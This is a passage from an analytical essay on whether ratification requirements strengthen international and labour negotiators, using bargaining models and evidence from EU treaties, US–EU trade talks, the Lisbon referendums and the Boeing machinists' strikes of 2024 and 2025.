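If tough ratifiers are an advantage, both sides will want them. Suppose X and Y can each adopt a floor of 60 units before the talks, without seeing what the other does. If neither adopts it, they get 50 each. If only one does, that side gets 60 and the other 40. If both do, the talks fail and they get nothing. If both sides are equally likely to adopt a floor, that likelihood must be one in five for neither to gain by changing its behaviour. The talks then fail one time in 25, and each side averages 48 units instead of 50.

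*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) discusses a more general case in which each country chooses how tough its ratifier will be. When there is almost no uncertainty about whether the two sides' demands are compatible, the countries end up with the same even split they would get without ratifiers. With more uncertainty, each country still has a reason to choose a tougher ratifier, even though this makes a breakdown more likely. A country that counts on its ratification rule for leverage therefore assumes that its partner won't do the same.

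### What a doubtful partner charges

A simple example illustrates Putnam's warning that a partner will demand compensation for doubts about ratification, real or feigned. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100 units, and Y's ratifiers are certain to approve any deal that gives Y 60. X can have the other 40, but only by giving up another deal that is sure to bring it 40. If X trusts Y to deliver, the two deals are equally good. If X believes there is only an 80 percent chance of approval, its 40 units from Y are worth 32, and it would need 50 to match the other deal. No division of 100 units gives X 50 and Y 60, so Y has to give X something worth 8 units in advance, from outside the deal, or X will take the other deal. If X was only pretending to have doubts, it ends up 8 units better off than it would have been with either deal alone.

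Such doubts can spread to anything a government promises. Putnam reports that in the mid-1980s the Germans feared the Reagan administration would be politically unable to keep any promise to cut the US budget deficit, whatever the president intended. He calls this a key obstacle to economic coordination between the Western countries. He concludes that the American separation of powers strengthens American negotiators but also makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

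Ratifiers can sometimes make a promise more believable. Harstad points out that if several people have to agree before a country can abandon a policy, a partner has less reason to fear that the country will. This helps only once the deal has passed, and only if the ratifiers must also approve withdrawal.

### What ratifiers charge

Ratifiers usually know less about a deal than the negotiator who brings it to them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) compares them to a used-car buyer who knows roughly what cars are on the market and can guess why the seller picked this one, but cannot tell whether it is any good. Ratifiers may therefore refuse a deal they would have liked if they had understood it.

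In 1919, President Wilson insisted that Article X of the Versailles Treaty, on defending other members of the League of Nations, created a moral obligation, not a legal one. His refusal to rewrite it deepened the Senate's suspicions about its purpose. According to *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, similar fears of hidden motives contributed to the defeat of Theresa May's Brexit deal, which Parliament rejected three times.

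A leader can overcome such suspicion by offering domestic concessions in return for support. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines this in American arms control, starting from the saying that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have gone to China. It argues that a dovish president can also win approval for cooperation with an adversary, but has to make larger concessions than a hawk would.

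In their model, the president and a few specialists in Congress know whether the adversary will comply with a treaty, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. Suppose the senator gains 10 points from the treaty if the adversary complies and loses 20 if it cheats. If both seem equally likely, the senator expects to lose 5 points and votes no. A hawkish president would sign only if the adversary was going to comply, so the signature reassures the senator. But a dovish president who wants to cut weapons anyway might sign in either case, so the senator can't infer from the signature whether the adversary will comply.

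The dovish president can turn to a hawkish specialist whom other senators trust. Suppose the specialist would lose 3 points by endorsing a safe treaty, perhaps because the specialist's party would enjoy defeating the president, and 30 by endorsing a dangerous one. A favour worth 5 points would persuade the specialist to endorse a safe treaty but not a dangerous one, so other senators can rely on the endorsement even if they know about the favour.

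Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble winning approval for theirs. Jimmy Carter came close to securing the votes for SALT II by promising more defence spending, but a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union and made the concessions he needed to make too great. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Increases elsewhere may thus partly offset cuts in the weapons that a treaty covers.

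The senators who wanted more military spending presumably didn't see it as a drawback. But for a dovish government, a ratifier that wins 10 units abroad and demands 15 at home is a bad bargain. The model can't show how often this happens, because it assumes the adversary's concession is fixed. Carter's and Obama's opponents may also have helped them get better terms from Moscow.

### Voting on a deal or rewriting it

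The harm from needing approval also depends on whether the ratifiers can amend the deal. *A Note of how Re-elections Affect Climate Negotiations*, by Xu and Shogren, has a model that can be used to compare ratifiers who can amend with ratifiers who can't. In the model, a home and a foreign government each benefit from the total cut in emissions but pay for their own cuts. If they fail to agree, each makes only the cuts that suit it. Requiring the home legislature to ratify the deal never increases the home country's cuts or the total.

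Suppose each unit of cuts by either country is worth 10 points to each government, and a government that cuts A units loses A²/2 points. Without a deal, each government cuts 10 units, because cutting further would lose it more than the 10 points per unit it gains. The home legislator with the deciding vote values the benefits the same way but counts the home country's losses double. The home government makes the offer, which must leave the foreign government at least as well off as it would be without a deal.

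| Power of the home legislature | Home cuts | Foreign cuts | Total cuts | Home government's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 23 | 41 | 94.5 |
| vote yes or no | 17 | 22 | 39 | 93.8 |
| amend the deal | 12 | 17 | 29 | 65.5 |
| no deal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The legislator would reject the deal in the first row because it is worth about 84 points to them, while having no deal is worth 100. Under a yes-or-no vote, the government only has to trim the cuts until the legislator will approve them. A legislator who can amend the deal will instead make it as favourable to themselves as possible, as long as the foreign government still prefers it to no deal. The government then loses almost a third of its gain, and the deal achieves less than half of the additional cuts it would have achieved without a legislature.

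Foreign governments also have reason to hold back concessions if they expect a legislature to ask for more later. Because of this problem, Congress has sometimes agreed in advance not to amend trade deals.

Ratification slightly hurts the home government when it makes the offer, but helps it a lot when the foreign government does. Without a legislature, the foreign government would ask the home country to cut 23 units, cut 18 itself, and leave the home government no better off than without a deal. If the same legislator has to approve the offer, the foreign government does best by asking for 14 and cutting about 16. The home government then gains 48 points, as Schelling would predict.

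Voters can constrain a government without voting on the deal itself. Xu and Shogren added an election to the model and found that the home country can then concede more, making larger cuts than it would with no constraint at home. Suppose the opposition puts the cost of cuts at only 60 percent of the government's estimate, and the decisive voter puts it at 50 percent. To stay in office, the government has to match the deal the opposition would have made, which raises home cuts from 18 units to 26. A legislature that shares the views of the voter or of either party would approve that deal.

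Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, argue that formal ratification is rare and that leaders worry more about elections. They find that the Schelling conjecture holds only under some assumptions about how voters judge their leaders. In their model, a hawk can improve a bad deal after an election by threatening to leave it, but can't credibly threaten to leave a moderate deal because the hawk would rather keep it.

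Voters who look ahead therefore have most reason to choose the hawk when the existing deal is bad or there is none. A hawk who wants to be re-elected may reject a moderate deal that would benefit both countries. Melnick and Smith found that in extreme cases hawks accept worse terms than doves would.

### Good deals that ratifiers rule out

Putnam emphasizes that a small win-set helps a negotiator by ruling out bad deals, but it may rule out good ones too. Suppose X and Y can share a river under either of two treaties. One includes a jointly run dam and is worth 55 units to X and 65 to Y's negotiator. The other leaves out the dam and is worth 45 and 50. If Y's ratifiers won't accept foreign engineers on their territory, only the treaty without the dam can pass, and both negotiators are worse off.

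Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins examined many such possibilities in 1999. Humphreys summarises their findings as showing that a ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both, and may help a weak bargainer but hurt a strong one. The climate example fits this pattern, since strength there comes from the power to make the offer. Humphreys replies that ratifiers who can hold out for a better offer help their negotiator much more consistently.

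Exaggerating the ratifiers' objections can block a deal just as a real refusal would. Putnam warns that exaggeration can backfire when both sides are looking for new packages that would benefit both, because they need fairly accurate information about what each side's ratifiers care about. If Y's negotiator claims that the ratifiers oppose every kind of joint project, X may never propose a dam that Y's engineers could run alone.

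Ratifiers may refuse a deal they like because they won't be able to get out of it later. In one of Harstad's models, two people must both agree to start a policy and to end it. Suppose the policy costs the negotiator 40 units a year and the ratifier 60, and brings each of them the same benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If this year's benefit is 61, the ratifier would gain 1 unit by approving. But there is a one in five chance that next year's benefit will fall between 40 and 60, when the ratifier would want to stop and the negotiator wouldn't. The ratifier would then lose 10 units on average, which makes the expected loss 2 units. Because this is more than the 1 unit gain, the ratifier refuses a policy that would benefit both of them this year.

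Negotiators may respond to a ratification requirement by asking for less. Harstad describes research in which uncertainty about ratification leads them to agree to smaller contributions, so that every country is more likely to approve. A less demanding treaty may attract more countries, so this isn't always a loss. Negotiators may also avoid the ratification vote. In a study of the American role in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, Milkoreit found that President Obama built international support for a treaty without legally binding obligations so that it could bypass Congress. Other countries got American participation but gave up a binding American promise.

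### The argument for a freer hand

On this view, a negotiator is often better off with more discretion. The people at home can choose someone they trust, explain what they want and let that person close the deal. Cardona and Ponsati similarly find that a majority prefers full delegation when it can choose its delegate.

Groups may even arrive at such delegation on their own. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) studied a group whose members jointly make offers to an outsider without knowing the least the outsider will accept. Suppose the outsider is equally likely to accept 20 units or to insist on 40. If the group can make only one offer, members who value an agreement at more than 60 would do best to offer 40, which is certain to be accepted, while those who value it at less than 60 would do best to offer 20 and risk a refusal.

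Anesi and Buisseret found that when more offers will follow, members of a group negotiating with an outsider favour tougher offers than they would alone. A low offer tests what the outsider will accept. Once the members know that, they agree on what to offer next, and nobody has to fear that the others will choose badly. But every test risks a failed negotiation, so members who badly want an agreement give up some of their influence to reassure a wavering colleague, who then no longer needs to test the outsider. Over time, a single member ends up with all the authority to negotiate. This result supports delegation more directly than it counts against a final vote, because these members decide what to offer, whereas ratifiers only approve or reject a finished deal.

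The authority to settle without ratification still suits a firm negotiator better than a soft one. Y gets 52.5 units on average even when ratifiers reject a quarter of X's offers, while a negotiator who would settle for 20 gets only 20 when acting alone.

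## Evidence from treaties and trade talks

Researchers disagree about whether governments that need approval at home get better deals. Those who study European Union (EU) treaties, or trade disputes between the EU and the United States, mostly conclude that they do. Those who study the EU's everyday laws find almost no effect, and a collection of eleven diplomatic case studies gave the idea little general support. The findings differ partly because the negotiations differ, and partly because it is hard to measure the least a ratifier would accept, or what a negotiator gained from that limit.

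### What the records leave out

Ratifiers rarely reveal their floor, the worst deal they would accept, because they vote only on the deals that negotiators bring them, and negotiators try not to bring one that will fail. A treaty may pass easily because the legislature was undemanding, or because negotiators had already removed everything that a demanding one would refuse. Researchers therefore estimate floors from opinion polls, party positions and voting rules. These show roughly which deals ratifiers like, but ratifiers would also accept some deals they like much less.

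Talks that collapse leave no terms to compare, so ratifiers can look far more useful than they are. In the earlier case, Y's floor may be anywhere from 40 to 80 and X offers 70. A researcher who collects only ratified deals will find that Y got 70 every time, 20 more than an even split, but Y's average is 52.5 when failed talks are counted as zero. If the floor may be anywhere from 20 to 100, Y gets 60 in every ratified deal, 10 more than an even split, but its average across all talks is 30, which is 20 less than an even split.

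A sceptical legislature also tends to come with a sceptical government, especially in parliamentary systems, where the majority usually forms the government. If both want few changes and the treaty makes few, the government may have got its way because its parliament constrained it or because the government itself refused to sign anything more ambitious.

### Who won at Amsterdam

The EU's Treaty of Amsterdam, which fifteen governments signed in 1997, is a convenient test because European Parliament staff recorded what each government wanted before the final talks. The governments had reason to think about ratification because Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in June 1992. The governments started from an ambitious draft of 79 proposals and dropped 39 of them.

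Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, asked whether governments with sceptical parliaments gained more from those changes. They first identified each parliament's pivotal party, the one whose votes decide whether a treaty passes. Which party is pivotal depends on the voting rule. The Dutch parliament needed simple majorities in both chambers, while the Danish parliament needed the approval of five sixths of its members; otherwise the treaty went to a referendum. Hug and König then used a 1997 opinion survey to estimate each parliament's position, counting it as preferring no change in a policy area if fewer than half of the pivotal party's sympathisers wanted the EU to act there.

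Survey answers are a rough way to find a floor. In Finland, only 9 percent of the pivotal party's sympathisers wanted the EU to decide farming and fishing policy. Hug and König had to use that answer as parliament's view on a whole group of new EU policies, including energy, tourism and sport.

They measured a government's gain by how much closer the final treaty was to the government's preferences than the draft had been. One point is roughly one proposal decided in the government's favour. Each policy area in which only the government preferred no change was associated with a gain of 5.9 points. The gain was 5.7 points where only the parliament preferred no change, and 11.6 where both did. A parliament that preferred no change therefore added nearly the same amount whether or not the government agreed with it.

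However, the starting point of this measure favours sceptics. A government that opposed all 79 proposals would gain 39 points when the others dropped 39 of them, even if it had no influence. The natural alternative is to compare the final treaty with no treaty, since ratifiers choose between those two. This favours enthusiasts, who have more to gain from any treaty. Hug and König's tables contain the figures for both comparisons.

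| Country | Policy areas with a sceptical parliament, out of 6 | Government's gain compared with the draft | Government's gain compared with no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Austria | 4 | 4.8 | 23.8 |
| Denmark | 3 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Sweden | 3 | 26.8 | 12.8 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 28.3 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 1 | 14.8 | 4.3 |
| Belgium | 1 | −8.3 | 28.8 |

Belgium did worst of the fifteen countries by the first measure and best by the second, while Britain did second best by the first and worst by the second. Across all fifteen, the number of areas in which a country's parliament was sceptical correlates at about 0.4 with the first measure and almost not at all with the second.

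A fairer test compares governments that were equally keen on the draft to begin with, and for these the two measures give the same answer. After adjusting statistically for how keen governments were at the start, each additional area with a sceptical parliament is still associated with a gain of about 2 points. This is less than half of the 4.7 that Hug and König found when they looked at parliaments alone, and with only fifteen countries it could be chance. Denmark and Germany started with fairly similar views, and Denmark, which had the more sceptical parliament, did about twice as well by either measure.

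Slapin's *Veto Power* (2011) studied the same treaty with a longer list of issues (228) and different data on party positions. It compared how often each of fourteen governments got its way with the position of the party pivotal to ratification, on a seven-point scale from hostile to favourable towards the EU. The correlation was −0.65, so governments with more sceptical pivotal parties tended to get their way more often. After controlling for the government's own position, governments whose pivotal party was one point more sceptical got their way about 5 percentage points more often.

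A government may win often without having influence, simply because it agrees with others who are powerful. Slapin therefore also estimated how much each government's support changed the chance that an issue would enter the treaty, given what everyone else wanted. The correlation between this measure and the ratifiers' scepticism was only −0.29, which could easily arise by chance with fourteen countries.

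Sweden fits the Schelling conjecture well, since it had the most sceptical pivotal party and the most influence. When seven governments supported a proposal, it was about 20 percentage points more likely to enter the treaty if Sweden was one of them. Ireland, Finland and Britain had the next most sceptical pivotal parties, but Slapin found almost no sign that their support made a difference. France had considerable influence even though its government was more sceptical than its pivotal party, so the French parliament can hardly have been the source of that influence.

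Slapin's main explanation is the simpler one that every government had to sign the treaty, so any government content with the existing rules could block changes, whatever the country's size. He also found some evidence that ratifiers had an additional effect, but noted that he could not test this adequately because there were too few countries and the positions of governments and pivotal parties were too similar.

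### How divided a government can be

König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, found that the governments that did best in the Amsterdam Treaty negotiations had a sceptical parliament and were themselves only moderately in favour of further integration. Governments much keener than their parliaments did poorly. This differs from the final-offer calculation with a known floor, in which a tough ratifier helps a soft negotiator most.

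They called a government divided on a policy area if the governing parties on average wanted more integration and the pivotal party didn't. They expected division to help a government only if it was less keen on integration than the average of the other governments. Such a government can plausibly say that it wants an agreement but can't go much further. A very keen government with a sceptical parliament may have to accept a treaty that suits its parliament much better than it suits the government.

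Denmark fitted this description on both policy and EU institutions, and the treaty ended up closer to its wishes than to any other country's. Austria and Finland also seemed to benefit. France, Italy and the Netherlands had the unhelpful kind of division and ended up further from what they wanted. Sweden had it too, but did well anyway. The comparison rests on only ten instances in seven countries, and it leaves out another Danish advantage. The other governments knew about Denmark's five-sixths rule and remembered the lost Maastricht referendum, so they didn't have to rely on opinion polls to judge a Danish warning.

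König and Slapin also used a model of alternating offers to predict the treaty. They assumed that a government became more patient with every policy area in which its parliament was sceptical. Finland's parliament was sceptical in five areas out of six, so in the model Finland lost only a sixth of a deal's value with each round of delay. The European Parliament, which had no ratifiers of its own, lost everything by waiting. When the two bargained in the model, Finland got 83 percent of what they were dividing.

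On policy issues, this match produced a prediction closer to the real treaty than any version that left out national parliaments. Its distance from the treaty was 0.70 on the model's scale, compared with 1.24 for the best of those versions. On institutional issues, leaving them out worked slightly better, with a distance of 1.01 compared with 1.09. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of gains, because the model assumes that a sceptical parliament makes a government patient. A good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the treaty, but other assumptions might be too.

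### Everyday European laws

Most EU decisions are less dramatic than treaties. In 1999, EU ministers were considering a law to let manufacturers use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate. Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, held it up for years. The final law allowed up to six kinds of vegetable fat, provided they came from developing countries, and Britain and Ireland kept their exemption for milky household chocolate. Opposition at home won Belgium and France a long delay and fairly modest changes.

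In *Nash versus Schelling*, Bailer and Schneider (2006) used this dispute to introduce a wider test of whether adding domestic constraints to a standard bargaining model made it better at predicting EU laws. The improvement was small. The best version combined the powers of domestic institutions with differences in political outlook, while versions based on political outlook alone, or on whether governments had made threats, predicted poorly.

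In *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010), a later test, Schneider, Finke and Bailer found that adding domestic constraints to Nash's bargaining model made its predictions slightly worse. The basic model predicts the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a failed negotiation. The test covered 162 disputed issues in 66 proposed laws. More than 150 officials and other experts had placed each government's position, and the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100.

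The version with domestic constraints assumed that a constrained government would be left with more if talks failed, and would therefore get more in a deal. Schneider and colleagues measured the constraint by multiplying the powers of the national parliament's committee on EU affairs by the political distance between the committee and the government. The basic model's predictions were off by 21.0 points on average, compared with 22.9 for the version with constraints. The basic model's predictions were within 10 points of the real outcome on 70 of the issues, compared with 63 for the version with constraints.

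The result depends a little on the voting rule. On 39 issues that required unanimity among governments and only an opinion from the European Parliament, the constraints reduced the average prediction error from 16.3 to 16.1. On the 12 issues that required unanimity and where the Parliament could also block the law, they increased the error. These results don't suggest that the overall average hides a large effect.

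The Schelling conjecture may do worse here than at Amsterdam for several reasons. Schneider and colleagues suggest that constraints on different governments often cancel each other out. In *Evidence with insight*, a chapter on a larger comparison of models using the same 66 proposals, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) point to governments' habit of seeking unanimous agreement even when a majority could impose its will. Governments that expect to need one another's help soon have reason to avoid threats.

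The committees are also poor substitutes for ratifiers. Some can give their minister binding instructions, but others can do little more than share information. A committee that can't reject the final deal gives a minister little excuse for refusing concessions. The results are better evidence about parliamentary oversight, and perhaps about mandates, than about a final vote.

The most accurate version of the model accounted for how much each government cared about an issue. Governments that cared more did worse because they had more reason to settle. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, similarly found that pressure from financial markets weakened debtor countries in negotiations during the euro crisis. Schelling had a different kind of weakness in mind, since an urgent need for a deal makes a refusal harder to believe.

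### Farm subsidies and a reopened deal

The trade talks between Europe and the United States from 1986 to 1993 provide stronger evidence, because Europe's rules for approving a deal changed during the talks. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, chose these two partners partly because their economies were about the same size. They argue that Europe's frequent successes came largely from its institutions. The European Commission negotiates, but the member states set its mandate and must approve the result, and one determined government may be able to block it.

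The Americans opened by demanding an end to all farm subsidies by 2000. The Europeans could agree among themselves only on what their most reluctant member would accept, and France was determined to keep export subsidies. Ministers failed to reach a deal in December 1990 and again a year later. In May 1992 the member states reformed their own farm policy and gave the Commission more room to negotiate. That November the Commission reached the Blair House agreement with the Americans, over strong French opposition. The two sides agreed to cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent and spending on them by 36 percent over six years.

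French farmers protested violently, and a new government came to power in March 1993 after a campaign in which the deal was a central issue. France demanded tighter control of the Commission. In September, the member states agreed to ask the Americans to "clarify" the deal and informally decided to approve the final trade package only by consensus, which gave France back its veto. The Americans refused to reopen the deal, then gave way. A member of their delegation later wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down" of it.

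The two versions of the deal can be compared unusually directly because the countries, the subject and most of the economic conditions were the same. Between the first version and the second, however, the French government regained the power to refuse, and the American concessions are hard to explain without that change. But the Americans were also short of time. The law that guaranteed an up-or-down vote in Congress was about to expire, and the talks had to end by 15 December 1993. A threat to block the deal would probably have been less effective a year earlier.

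Europe got the first version of the deal by relaxing its approval rules, then got a better one by tightening them again. The order also mattered, because if the French veto had been firm throughout, there might have been no deal.

The United States used the same tactic, warning that Congress would retaliate against European subsidies and reject a deal without visible European concessions. Both sides therefore had credible ratifiers, as Panama and the United States did in the canal talks. So Clark and colleagues can't isolate how much leverage Europe's ratifiers gave it.

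A statistical study by Duchesne examined disputes under Section 301, an American law that allows retaliation against trade practices the government considers unfair. It found that between 1975 and 1993 the United States did worse against targets with more institutions that could block a concession. The United States was much more successful against Japan than against Europe. In Japan, a government with a parliamentary majority faced no such institution.

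Other differences between Japan and Europe could also explain this. By one measure, the United States was about three times as exposed as Europe to a trade war between them, while Japan was about three times as exposed as the United States. Clark and colleagues also believe that most disputes ended before they became formal cases, either because the American complaint was weak or because the target gave in. The remaining cases are those that neither side could win easily, so they may not show how governments under constraint do in general.

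### Eleven case studies

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. In it, other political scientists apply the two-level game, which Putnam had proposed five years earlier. The studies show how an international agreement can fail when negotiators ignore people at home. But according to Hug and König, whose own results favour the simple version of the theory, the studies provided hardly any general support for it.

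One of the studies, by John Odell, compared two American trade threats in the mid-1980s. One was against the European Community, which had raised barriers to American animal feed after Spain and Portugal joined. The other was against Brazil, which was protecting its computer industry. The United States was more successful against the Europeans. Clark and colleagues use this to argue that economic size doesn't determine who wins, but the result also fits poorly with their own explanation, because the Europeans gave up more despite having more governments to satisfy.

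Hug and König think the results may be mixed because so much depends on the details, as Hammond and Prins had found in theory. Eleven negotiations on very different subjects would then produce mixed results even if every one followed the theory.

It may also matter whether leaders inherit a constraint or choose one. The Danish five-sixths rule existed before the Amsterdam talks, so nobody could dismiss it as a trick. A leader who stirs up opposition during negotiations looks more like a bluffer. The political scientist Dan Reiter has argued that states don't tie their own hands to make commitments to go to war more credible. His argument is about war, not ratification, but both kinds of commitment come from the same theory of Schelling's, and leaders may avoid them in both cases to keep the option to back down.

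### Deals that ratifiers prevent

The drawbacks of a ratification requirement are harder to see than its benefits, since nobody records the deals that negotiators never attempted. The Amsterdam talks reveal some of these drawbacks because the governments wrote down what they were considering before they dropped it.

All fifteen governments supported a proposal to simplify the EU's treaties, but they couldn't agree how to do it. According to the European Parliament's records, they also feared that a new consolidated text would run into trouble at ratification and endanger whole parts of the treaty. They left it out. Ratifiers may have blocked the proposal without anyone knowing whether they would have objected to it.

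To estimate how common this was, Slapin found the most sceptical pivotal party in any of the parliaments for each policy area, since one refusal could stop the treaty. These parties were most hostile on fiscal policy and least hostile on the environment. Other things being equal, an environmental proposal was 14 percentage points more likely to enter the treaty than a fiscal one. The difference is large enough to matter but not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or considerably larger.

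Requiring every government's agreement had a clearer effect. Once five of the fifteen governments preferred to leave an issue alone, the chance of change fell below one half, although the other ten would easily have won a majority vote. On issues concerning the EU's own institutions, six such governments made change virtually impossible. Slapin counted governments with no recorded position as preferring no change, so some of the apparent opposition may have been indifference. When he counted only stated preferences, about four opposing governments were usually enough to prevent a change.

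These figures describe a vote among the negotiators, but they suggest what a strict voting rule can do to any group that has to approve a deal. They don't show that the dropped proposals were good. Governments dropped eight of the nine proposals on new policies, and a lower threshold would hardly have saved those, because fourteen of the fifteen governments had preferred no change in that area to the draft.

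Delay can be damaging even when a deal eventually passes. In late 1993, after Maastricht, a senior member of Germany's governing party proposed a smaller European Commission and a new voting system that gave more weight to population. Large countries broadly supported such changes, but small ones resisted them. Governments failed to agree at Amsterdam in 1997, and the small countries largely protected the existing arrangements again at Nice in 2000. A convention then included both reforms in a draft constitution, which French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005. Governments put the reforms into the Lisbon Treaty, which Irish voters rejected in June 2008. The matter was not settled until October 2009.

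### Before and after a refusal

The Irish vote also shows that voters can win a concession by rejecting a treaty. Under the Lisbon Treaty, Ireland stood to lose its guaranteed member of the Commission, and opponents had campaigned on this. After the vote, the other governments promised that every country would keep its commissioner. Irish voters then approved the treaty in a second referendum.

Like the reopened farm deal, this case avoids much of the measurement problem, since there is no need to guess from a survey the minimum that ratifiers would accept. The first text shows what the other governments were willing to offer when they expected approval, and the guarantee shows what they added after a refusal. Ireland was also a small country facing more than twenty others, so it is hard to attribute the concession to its economic weight.

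A refusal doesn't always achieve this much. The Lisbon Treaty kept many of the main institutional changes, including the new voting system, that French and Dutch voters had rejected in the constitution. The Irish objection may have been easier to satisfy because it concerned a specific term that other small countries also disliked. If opponents have many different complaints, the other side can't tell which concession would change the result, and may reasonably offer little.

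Cases like the Irish and French refusals can show that needing approval sometimes wins better terms, but not how often, because people remember them for the renewed talks and second deal that followed. The Amsterdam data are less prone to this selection bias because they include governments that gained little, but they all come from a treaty that passed. They support a modest advantage for governments with sceptical ratifiers, but don't show how much of it comes from a government's own power to say no. The weak results for everyday laws are sound evidence about parliamentary committees, but most of those committees had no final vote to use as leverage.

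## Evidence from votes by union members and shareholders

Union members sometimes vote down a contract and then vote on a revised one a few weeks later. A rejected treaty seldom leads to a second offer so quickly. Contract disputes therefore provide many more chances to compare a first offer with a second, as one can with the Irish votes on the Lisbon Treaty.

### What a rejected contract reveals

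If union members vote to reject an offer of 50 units, the employer no longer has to take their negotiator's word that 50 is too little. This is the purpose of the trial agreements that Putnam mentions. If the members later accept 60, the lowest offer they would accept is probably between 50 and 60.

The union's leverage also depends on how many members reject the offer. If 95 percent do, a slightly better offer is unlikely to pass, but a 51 percent refusal gives the union much less leverage because the employer only has to change a few minds.

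A refusal doesn't always reveal the least that voters would accept, because they may be holding out for a better deal. That minimum can also change. A strike becomes harder to bear as savings run out, so union members may accept in November what they refused in August.

### Boeing in Seattle, 2024

In September 2024, Boeing and the leaders of its machinists' union in the Seattle area agreed on a four-year contract with raises totalling 25 percent. The union had asked for 40 percent over three years, but its president called the deal the "best contract we've negotiated", according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Cleared for Takeoff* (2024). The members went on strike after 95 percent of them rejected the contract.

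Boeing then made what it called a final offer, which raised the pay increase to 30 percent and the signing bonus from $3,000 to $6,000. The union refused to hold a vote, saying that Boeing's deadline left too little time to explain the terms or find places to vote, according to FreightWaves' *IAM negotiators say union won’t vote on Boeing’s ‘final’ contract offer*. In October, about two-thirds of members rejected another offer. Labor Notes' *Boeing Machinists End 53-Day Strike with 38 Percent Raise* (2024) described that offer as only slightly worse than the one 59 percent accepted on 4 November.

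Boeing's *Contract Highlights* (2024) compares the final terms with the September offer. The raises grew from 25 to 38 percent and the signing bonus from $3,000 to $12,000. Boeing also restored an annual bonus plan it had wanted to end. Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum (2024) noted in *Boeing machinists strike finally ends as workers vote to accept contract* that Boeing never agreed to the union's demand to bring back the old pension.

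These percentages are sums of four annual raises. Because the raises compound, pay rises by about 27 percent over the four years under the first offer and by about 44 percent under the final one. Compared with the first offer, the final contract pays a worker an extra 40 percent of a year's pay at the old rate over four years, if each raise lasts a full year, plus $9,000 more in signing bonus. The 53-day strike cost the same worker about 16 percent of a year's pay at the old rate, not counting overtime or lost benefits. Most members therefore gained much more than they lost by rejecting the first offer.

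This is unusually direct evidence for the Schelling conjecture, because the union's own leaders had already settled for less. If they could have signed without a vote, the 25 percent contract would presumably have taken effect. The members' refusal would have achieved little without the strike, though, and Boeing was in a weak financial position to withstand one. It had just reported a $6 billion loss for the third quarter, according to OPB's *Boeing machinists approve contract, bringing an end to a bruising seven-week strike* (2024). Bloomberg Law calculated in *Boeing Deal's Big Compensation Bump Raises Bar for Other Unions* (2024) that the contract members finally approved had the largest average annual increase in compensation of any manufacturing union contract ratified that year.

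The minimum that members would accept may also have fallen by the end. OPB reported that union leaders backed the last offer and warned that the next one might be worse. That may help explain why two-thirds voted against one contract and, within two weeks, 59 percent voted for a slightly better one.

### Boeing in St. Louis, 2025

The same union represents about 3,200 workers at Boeing's military plants around St. Louis. They rejected two offers in the summer of 2025 and went on strike on 4 August (IAM Union, *IAM District 837 Members in St. Louis Reject Latest Boeing Offer*, 2025). Their negotiators agreed to a third proposal on 10 September, but 57 percent of voters rejected it two days later (St. Louis Public Radio, *Union rejects third Boeing St. Louis contract proposal, strike continues*, 2025). FlightGlobal suggested that the signing bonus was the main obstacle, since Boeing had withdrawn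 the $5,000 it offered in the summer.

The union then drafted a contract without consulting Boeing, had its members approve it, and sent it to the company as a deal certain to pass. The IAM Union (2025) put the difference between this contract and Boeing's rejected offer at roughly $40 million, or about $12,500 per member. Boeing said it would not consider the terms (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms*, 2025). Advance approval removed any doubt about ratification, but it gave Boeing no new reason to think that members would reject a less generous offer.

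Boeing published summaries of its offers, including *Last, Best and Final Offer Summary* (2025) in July, *Revised Strike Settlement Offer* (2025) in October and *Nov. 10 Offer* (2025). The table compares the offers' main terms with those of the union's contract.

| Offer | General raises | Signing bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 31 July | 20% over four years | $5,000 | members refused |
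| Union, 19 September | 20% over four years | $10,000 | members approved, Boeing refused |
| Boeing, 29 September | 24% over five years | $4,000 | no vote |
| Boeing, 22 October | 24% over five years | $3,000 | 51% refused |
| Boeing, 10 November | 24% over five years | $6,000 | 68% approved |

The final contract was hardly better than the one members had refused before the strike. Its general raises were 8 percent in the first year and 4 percent in each of the next three, the same as in July. The total is higher only because the contract adds a fifth year with another 4 percent. The signing bonus rose by $1,000, but an hourly bonus for good attendance fell from 50 cents to 25. Workers at the top of their pay scale, who receive lump sums in place of some raises, did slightly better. Someone who started on $80,000 would get about $2,700 more over the first four years, not counting the attendance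 pay.

The strike lasted 102 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025). On a web page for strikers, *Revised Strike Settlement Offer*, Boeing estimated that each had lost $27,000 by day 92, as well as $4,400 in benefits. The $27,000 includes the $5,000 bonus from the summer, but the final contract also paid a bonus, so a fairer figure is about $22,000 in lost wages. Boeing had reason to stress the losses because it wanted its employees back, although its figure leaves out overtime. Even if the true loss was half as large, it was several times what most members gained.

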